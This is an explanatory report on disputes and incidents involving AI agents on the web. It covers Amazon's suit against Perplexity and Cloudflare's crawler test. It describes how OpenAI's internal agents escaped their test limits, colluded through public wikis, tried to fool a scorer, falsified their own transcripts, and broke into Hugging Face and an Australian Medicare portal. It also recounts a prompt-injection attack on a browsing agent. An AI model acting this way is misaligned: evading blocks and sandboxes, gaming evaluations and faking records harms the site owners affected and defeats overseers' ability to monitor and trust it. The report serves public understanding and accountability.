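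Amazon then rewrote its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation matters because the appeals judges had left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. According to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge indicated at a November 20 hearing that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by December 1 a judge had trimmed the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove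 them.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does Perplexity "access" Amazon's computers when a customer sends Comet there? | Probably not, on the evidence the appeals court had in August |
| Is the customer's permission enough if Amazon objects? | Chesney thought it probably wasn't; the appeals court did not reach the question |
| Must an agent identify itself? | The appeals court did not rule on this |
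| Can Amazon restrict agents through its terms of service? | The appeals court said its ruling doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms for its users |
| Could Perplexity be liable under other laws, such as tort law? | The appeals court left this open |

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity faced a similar accusation from Cloudflare in August 2025, this time about the software that fetches pages for its search engine. Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had forbidden its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked both names that Perplexity declares, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

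In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could easily discover. It posted instructions on them forbidding all automated visitors and set up rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity's AI about the domains, and the AI gave detailed answers about their content.

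Corral and colleagues report that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another crawler came, identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used network addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between them when it met restrictions. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day across its network and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones, which would make the undeclared share 11 to 23 percent. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped when robots.txt disallowed it, and also when Cloudflare removed that instruction but showed it a block page.

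Perplexity replied that its user-driven agents fetch pages only when a user asks for something specific. According to The Verge Today, it also said Cloudflare had "confused" its traffic with 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only "occasionally".

This reply casts more doubt on Cloudflare's traffic count than on its test. Cloudflare may have attributed other companies' traffic to Perplexity, and outsiders can't check because it didn't publish enough detail about the machine learning and network signals it used to identify the undeclared crawler. But a mistake in the count wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on domains that almost nobody knew about. If BrowserBase fetched those pages, it presumably did so for Perplexity. Corral and colleagues don't say how many domains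 they used or how many questions they asked, so the test is better evidence that the evasion happened than of how often.

The argument that a user asked for the page might excuse Perplexity for ignoring robots.txt, but it is a weak response to the block, because the sites had refused Perplexity-User by name. The August 2026 ruling on Comet may not help Perplexity either, because Comet's requests to Amazon came from the customer's own browser, whereas the search engine gets its pages through servers.

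Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result. Its post assured readers that customers of its bot-management service who already had a blocking rule were protected, and a month earlier the company had begun letting websites ask AI companies to pay for crawling. An independent repeat of the test would therefore be valuable, and it would require only a few new domains and access to the servers' logs.

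### Identifying an agent and accepting a refusal

Amazon asks agents both to identify themselves and to obey its decisions about access. After it blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". An agent could tell Amazon what it is and who operates it without having to accept a refusal, if the law guaranteed the customer's right to use it. Without such a guarantee, Amazon would probably use the information to refuse the agent. Smith notes that the user-agent string Amazon wanted from Comet would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant.

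Security is one reason for agents to identify themselves. A browsing agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an image and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Educated Guesswork describes an attack that Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated on Comet. A user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and instructions hidden on the page led the agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. A similar attack might make an agent order goods on Amazon. If the agent didn't identify itself, Amazon's log could show an ordinary purchase by the customer. A label would help fraud investigators recognize that the agent might have been hijacked and know which company to ask for the transcript.

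But Amazon had little evidence of this happening in its own store. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that example wasn't about Amazon. The Chrome string is also weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because other Chromium browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave often send it too so that sites work properly, as Educated Guesswork notes. Changing the software to escape a block would be much more serious, if Amazon can prove that Perplexity did so. A signed request could identify the agent without breaking sites, since the browser could keep its Chrome string.

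Perplexity's "same permissions" argument supports letting an agent use its owner's account, but not hiding the agent from Amazon. An executive's personal assistant can spend the executive's money and still identify themselves. The argument works much better against a general right to refuse agents. Amazon sells places in its search results and launched its own agents in 2025, while a customer's agent can ignore the ads and rank products by what the customer wants. Kaba's letter lists as a harm that Comet may not select the best recommendations for Amazon's customers. If a shop that large can exclude any agent it likes, it can protect its advertising and make rival agents much less useful. Educated Guesswork adds that a site could use the same reasoning against browsers that block ads.

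Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need the cooperation of the restaurants they order from. The comparison fits Buy with Pro, which placed orders through Perplexity's own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because the customer already has an Amazon account and is using different software to reach it.

Lawmakers could separate the two demands by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting the reasons a dominant shop may refuse them. A shop could refuse an agent because of fraud, excessive traffic or an unrepaired security flaw, but not because it ignores advertisements. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since a shop could give a security reason for a commercial refusal, and somebody would need enough technical evidence to tell the difference. Muse may provide an early test. Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears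 to store customers' credentials and bypasses Amazon's personalised pages. Meta has said that Muse can't see passwords, and it began signing a few of the agent's requests about three weeks after the block. If Muse identified itself on every visit and Amazon still refused it, the remaining dispute would be about security and commerce.

For now, Amazon can still try to restrict agents through its contract with its customers. It could close the accounts of people who use agents anyway, but it would first have to recognise the agents, and it would be penalising customers whose business it wants.

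## The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board

Amazon knew which company to contact about Comet, but the moderator of DseWiki had much less information when thousands of unwanted pages appeared on the site in June 2026. DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The new pages came from AI agents that OpenAI was running internally, which were using them to exchange messages. The public learned this from independent researchers on September 4.

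### From the first test edits to the last

Sydney Von Arx, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, investigated the case with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, and their findings are in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task that required looking up facts online. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it.

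Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that many of the tasks had five questions and that many agents received exactly the same questions as earlier agents. An agent that found the answers on the wiki could respond at once. The researchers call this collusion, meaning that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developer didn't intend.

Willison (2026) gives the main dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On May 11, agents made test edits on another wiki's practice page. Their first posts on DseWiki, on May 24, were mostly lists of links useful for their task. The moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By then they were addressing one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results.

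The moderator deleted pages by hand for days. At the peak, the moderator was removing about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. By June 19 the agents had detected the deletions and begun making backup copies. Nine times, they also replaced the wiki's front page with their own list of links, and the moderator restored it.

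The posts almost stopped on June 22. A last burst, on a different topic, followed on July 1 and 2. The moderator finished repairing the site about five weeks after June 22.

Some agents tried to tamper with the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting research fellow at King's College London, considered this a hacking attempt. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI disputed that description. Most of the activity was closer to spam, though it created many hours of work for the moderator.

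### What the published counts measure

Seetharaman and Satter reported that agents made more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while collusion.wiki gives a figure of about 18,000 posts. The two figures are compatible because the larger one covers several sites and the researchers place most of the activity on DseWiki, although some news reports, including ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, attribute all 18,000 posts to it. With either total, Willison's figure of about 13,000 edits means that most of the activity fell in the week after June 16.

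An edit is one saved change to a page, so an agent that posted a message and corrected it twice would have made three edits. The true total may be slightly higher than any of these figures because DseWiki reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, and the researchers couldn't recover a few of the deleted pages.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* adds that the posts on DseWiki came from agents with 3,700 distinct self-given names over six weeks. That is four or five posts per name. The number of agents could be higher or lower than the number of names, since two agents could choose the same name and one agent could use several. Reports of "thousands of agents" are plausible, but only OpenAI's records could show how many there were.

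### How the researchers found the posts

Von Arx and her colleagues found the posts in late August without a tip from inside OpenAI. After the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, they had wondered whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website a read-only agent might still be able to write on. Its answers included early wikis and, after further questions, the name of the old software that DseWiki runs on.

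Several clues suggested that the posters were AI agents from OpenAI. They posted faster than people can and focused on the kind of technical questions companies use to train and test models. They called themselves agents, and about half chose names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs also indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses, as Seetharaman and Satter reported.

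None of this proves who ran the agents, since anybody can type "OpenAIResearcher" into a form and Azure has many other customers. Better evidence came on June 21, when 13 network addresses linked to OpenAI accessed the wiki. According to Mynavi News, the security news site The Hacker News confirmed that the addresses belonged to the company. The number of posts fell sharply the next day, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had discovered the activity and stopped it. The task could have ended that day for some other reason, but the timing makes that seem unlikely. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

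The posts are much weaker evidence of why the agents behaved as they did. The researchers could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their chains of thought, which OpenAI holds. They also couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test.

It is also unclear whether the agents were trying to hide. Seetharaman and Satter describe messages about evading detection, and some agents used an anonymity network. But Mynavi News, summarizing the research, reports that the posts didn't establish intent to conceal and that nobody knows why the agents used the network. They might have used it to avoid being noticed, or because that connection worked.

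Willison also asks how so many agents came to choose the same obscure wiki, a question the public data can't answer. He suggests that if the agents were in training, the process may have rewarded those that used the site, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. OpenAI could check this by comparing transcripts from different stages of training.

### The search for more sites

Other people began searching within hours of the researchers publishing their data. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers, who call their group Swarmchasers, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September 10. Most of the sites held only a few posts, and much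 of the evidence had no independent confirmation.

In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups. The software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found traces on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The investigators looked for identical strings of text, similar usernames and work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. The reporters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to put the number above 10.

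The sites were mostly wikis, pages for storing text, and link-shortening services run by two universities. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page recorded tens of thousands of agent requests and exposed someone's access key to an FBI crime-statistics service.

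Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, searched the public scan reports on urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security threats. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. They are fairly confident about the activity from March 6 onwards, which began more than two months before the first test edits on a wiki. They are less sure about the scans from November, which were simpler attempts to retrieve statistics from some of the same sources.

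In three cases, agents that couldn't get public data by ordinary means tried to break into the website that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues warn that their records are incomplete. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the DseWiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. The wider activity on urlquery.net also collapsed on the same day as the posts on DseWiki, which suggests that one operator was behind much of both. Similar scans continued as late as September 16, so either some of the agents were still running or somebody else's agents behaved the same way.

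A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive. It reported two more failed attempts to break in, at the US Department of Education and at Library and Archives Canada, along with aggressive requests to many other US government sites. It found no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

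Other researchers drew on Transluce's data. Rowan Howard-Jones reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and late June and bypassed a filter meant to keep them out. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, told reporters that this bordered on hacking but was mainly very aggressive data collection, according to Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026).

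The evidence that these agents belonged to OpenAI varies a great deal from site to site.

| Attribution | Sites | Evidence about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by OpenAI | DseWiki; sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | OpenAI's own statements |
| Attributed to OpenAI's agents by researchers | Data USA; the UN trade site; the chemistry wiki and others on the investigators' lists | Matching text, names, targets or timing |
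| Not attributed to any operator | Most of the Swarmchasers' 14 sites; the University of New Mexico library | Signs of an AI agent, but no direct link to a company |

Some sites probably belong in more than one row, because the volunteers' lists overlapped and the volunteers applied different standards. The Australian institute is also hard to place. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were involved in incidents on Australian government websites, and Cable and colleagues think these incidents probably include the attempt they found.

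OpenAI confirmed only some of the reported activity. In its statement about DseWiki, it said its agents had written to "several internet sites" but did not name the others. It said its agents had viewed only public information on the Commerce Department and SEC sites, according to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026). It was still investigating the report about the Department of Education and reviewing the findings about the UN site.

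Some later discoveries involved agents with no known link to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from October 14 of agents searching historical newspapers, but their model and operator are unknown. Another report from that day describes models from other developers, including Grok 4.5, trying to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests.

### Who knew, and when

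| Who | Date | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| DseWiki's moderator | June 2 | Unwanted pages were appearing on the wiki |
| OpenAI | Probably June 21 | Its agents were posting there |
| Nightingale's researchers | Late August | The posts existed and probably came from OpenAI's agents |
| Congress | August 31 | Unspecified "activities" had taken place in May and June |
| Public | September 4 | The researchers' findings and Reuters' report |
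| European Commission | By September 7 | OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki |

Reports that OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks are probably correct. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had learned of it weeks before September 4 and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The visits on June 21 suggest that some employees had known for almost 11 weeks by September 4. They don't show that executives knew that early, and OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the incident.

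The evidence that OpenAI suppressed an investigation is more disputed. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts to look more widely at agent activity had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that executives pressured employees to keep quiet, but she attributes this to the Reuters article, which doesn't go quite that far.

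Willison finds it hard to understand why OpenAI would cover this up, since the evidence was on public websites. But nobody outside OpenAI connected it to the company in the two months after the posts stopped. A company could reasonably have expected an abandoned wiki to go unnoticed for longer.

The claim about a footnote in OpenAI's reply to Congress is harder to confirm. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI about its recent security incidents (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). OpenAI replied on August 31. In a follow-up letter two days later, Casar (2026) quotes a footnote in the reply that mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complains that OpenAI didn't describe these activities or say how many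 there were.

The dates fit the wiki posts, but they also fit other events, such as the Hugging Face case, in which the agents first broke through OpenAI's internet restrictions on May 26, according to Casar's letter. The footnote may refer to the wiki, to something else or to both. No member of Congress could have learned about the wiki from the words Casar quotes. Casar had asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, which gave OpenAI a clear opportunity to mention the wiki. On September 9, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI when it had become aware of the other sites and requested a full list by September 24.

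European regulators may have known more than Congress did. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report came before or after the news broke. A later section covers whether the law required a report.

OpenAI explained that it hadn't regarded the wiki activity as a security incident. It considered the activity another case of misalignment, in which an AI system doesn't follow its developer's intentions, and had already described similar behaviour in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE. The company acknowledged that its practice needed to change. In the statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents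 and promised a reporting framework. It had declined to comment on the findings before publication because Reuters and the researchers wouldn't show it the report.

This explains why OpenAI might not have issued a security notice, but it is a poor reason for leaving the wiki's moderator to clean up pages without knowing where they came from. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that the company hadn't contacted him. The reporters couldn't reach DseWiki's operator, whom OpenAI may have written to directly.

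### What a search from outside can establish

The researchers could tell from public traces when the DseWiki posts appeared and roughly what the agents were doing. This was possible only because the agents had written on public pages, the wiki had kept its history, and many of the agents had named themselves after OpenAI. If the agents had used neutral names on a site without public logs, the moderator would have taken the posts for spam and nobody else would have seen them.

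The number of sites found is therefore not an estimate of how many sites agents used. Von Arx told Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there." The true number could also be lower than the number found, since volunteers may have mistaken ordinary bots or another company's agents for OpenAI's.

The agreement between investigators also provides limited reassurance, because most of them started from the text and names on DseWiki and so were likely to find the same group of agents on similar sites. An unrelated group that used different phrases could have been just as active without appearing in any of their searches. Transluce's work is valuable partly because it began with another source of records and found activity from months earlier.

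OpenAI could produce a much better count from its own transcripts and network records. It said in September that most cases it had identified so far were of low severity, with little or no verifiable effect on outside services, but that the full review could take months. Outsiders can test parts of that account by checking whether it includes the sites they have found, but they can't check cases that left no public trace.

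If the agents' requests had carried a label naming OpenAI, the moderator could have checked the wiki's server log on June 2, two weeks before the surge, and known which company to contact. Willison infers that the agents' web traffic passed through a proxy, a server that forwards requests, and that OpenAI controlled it. If so, the company could have added its name to the user-agent string there, or signed the requests with Web Bot Auth, whatever names the agents gave themselves. Requests that took another route would have lacked the label, but the moderator needed only a few labelled ones.

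## The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and how they were disclosed

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, about 700 of these agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Australian government did not notice the Medicare breach until it read an email that OpenAI had sent 83 days later.

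### How two companies found the same attack

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was running the test on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the company had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had set up the test to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

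Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion around July 13. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran an open model on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face could describe in detail what the agents had done, but it didn't know which model they used or who was running them.

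OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't connected them with the attack. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them, and had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

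OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, and said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The quoted claim is accurate only for the activity on OpenAI's own systems. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify the victim if Hugging Face hadn't compared evidence with it.

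OpenAI had also missed earlier opportunities to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server that supplied them with software. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, shut it down and fixed the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

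OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI had detected the activity several times, so better logging alone would not have prevented the attack. Someone also needed to recognize that the alarms were related and have the authority to stop the tests.

### What METR was able to investigate

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration,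 and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to fit the board. The investigators reassembled these into roughly 6,000 files and found about 63,000 separate messages, with a few thousand more items left to classify. They then matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that had written or read them. If an agent asked the board for help, for example, the investigators could look up why and what it did with the answer.

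The first batch of about 285 transcripts was much less complete than the later set. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the agents that sent them were in this larger set. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could read a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

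About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many had been assigned to exploit a flaw that couldn't be exploited. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore began looking for ways to fool the scorer, with one agent assigning much of the work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents were taking part by the afternoon of July 11.

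Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's July announcement had said that they were trying to obtain the test's solutions. The difference matters because agents that only wanted the solutions had little reason to continue once they could generate them, but these agents were trying to deceive the system that checked their work. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected.

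The agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts, making them show one command while the agents ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contain such fakes. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed more careful ones, so the transcripts are a less certain record of what the agents did.

Redwood Research, which also published the report, lists other limits. The investigators couldn't run the internal model that drove about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request the data they needed. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that drove the other 5 percent of the attacking agents,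 did most of the reading. The reading agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could in principle have lied. The message count should be fairly reliable because it comes from the board itself, but the accounts of what particular agents intended deserve more caution.

The agreement also excluded the message boards of May, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's safeguards, handling of the incident and planned fixes. The first two fell outside the agreed period. That period began on June 26, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the work to July 7 to July 13. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had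 itself called for broader investigations, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face investigation largely achieved that narrower aim. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own report to learn how training produced this behaviour and why nobody stopped the tests in June, and that report wasn't shown before publication to Wijk and colleagues. They also knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this influenced their judgement while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and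 then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in Australia, which was still June 18 in the United States. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the statistics portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. It retrieved public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and the government believes no personal information was involved.

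OpenAI discovered the breach almost two months later, during a review of its agents' past behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10.

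The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws, and agency staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time.

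OpenAI said it took time to report the breach after discovering it because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also said that its models had taken actions it didn't intend. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the delay was far too long and that using a public mailbox was unacceptable. OpenAI had at least one easy opportunity to tell the government sooner, because the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, although Altman may not have known.

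The government's own systems didn't detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese asked investigators to find out why. The early official account may also have been too reassuring about other websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles describing the agent's contact with three other government bodies as "entirely normal". One of these was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where, according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data before it turned to Medicare. Transluce had found signs of an attempted break-in there, as described earlier.

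### The delays compared

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain unauthorised access | July 11 (day 0) | June 19 (day 0) |
| Victim notices | About July 13 (day 2) | September 11, from OpenAI's email (day 84) |
| OpenAI first detects related activity | July 19 (day 8) | By August 12 (day 54) |
| OpenAI links its agents to the breach | July 20 (day 9) | By August 12 (day 54) |
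| OpenAI notifies the victim | July 20 (day 9) | September 10 (day 83) |
| Government learns | By July 16, from Hugging Face (day 5) | September 10, by email to the agency; September 15, cyber security centre (days 83 and 88) |
| Public learns of the breach | July 16, from Hugging Face (day 5) | September 24, from the government (day 97) |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | July 21, from OpenAI (day 10) | September 24, from the government (day 97) |

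The Medicare column uses Australian dates. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) gives a delay of 84 days before notice, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The starting date for Hugging Face depends on what counts as part of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face that begins on July 9, which would add two days to each Hugging Face figure.

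OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia. The same-day notice may make OpenAI look faster than it usually is, because Hugging Face had already found the attack, announced it and called in the authorities. Only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, so that delay is probably a better guide to how quickly it reports a breach nobody else has noticed. But this is only one case, and OpenAI found it while searching an enormous number of past runs.

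Faster reporting rules would have affected only the last 29 of the 83 days. During the first 54 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach but hadn't found it. Shortening that period would require better monitoring.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to report

Neither company had a settled public practice for reporting such cases before July. OpenAI added to its Hugging Face announcement as it learned more. On July 28, it said that agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to contact the services' owners. In mid-September, it disclosed six other cases of misaligned behaviour. The Australian government announced the Medicare breach about a week later.

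Anthropic began looking for similar cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day because transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet. A week later it reported that three models had gained access to real organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. One of the three was an internal research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluations, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

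Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, describes how the company then widened its search by running automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The monitors looked for agents that had broken out of their test environments and for environments that Anthropic had set up wrongly. They found no break-outs, but they did find setup mistakes that models had exploited, none of which had led to a breach of an outside system. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet. All four came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

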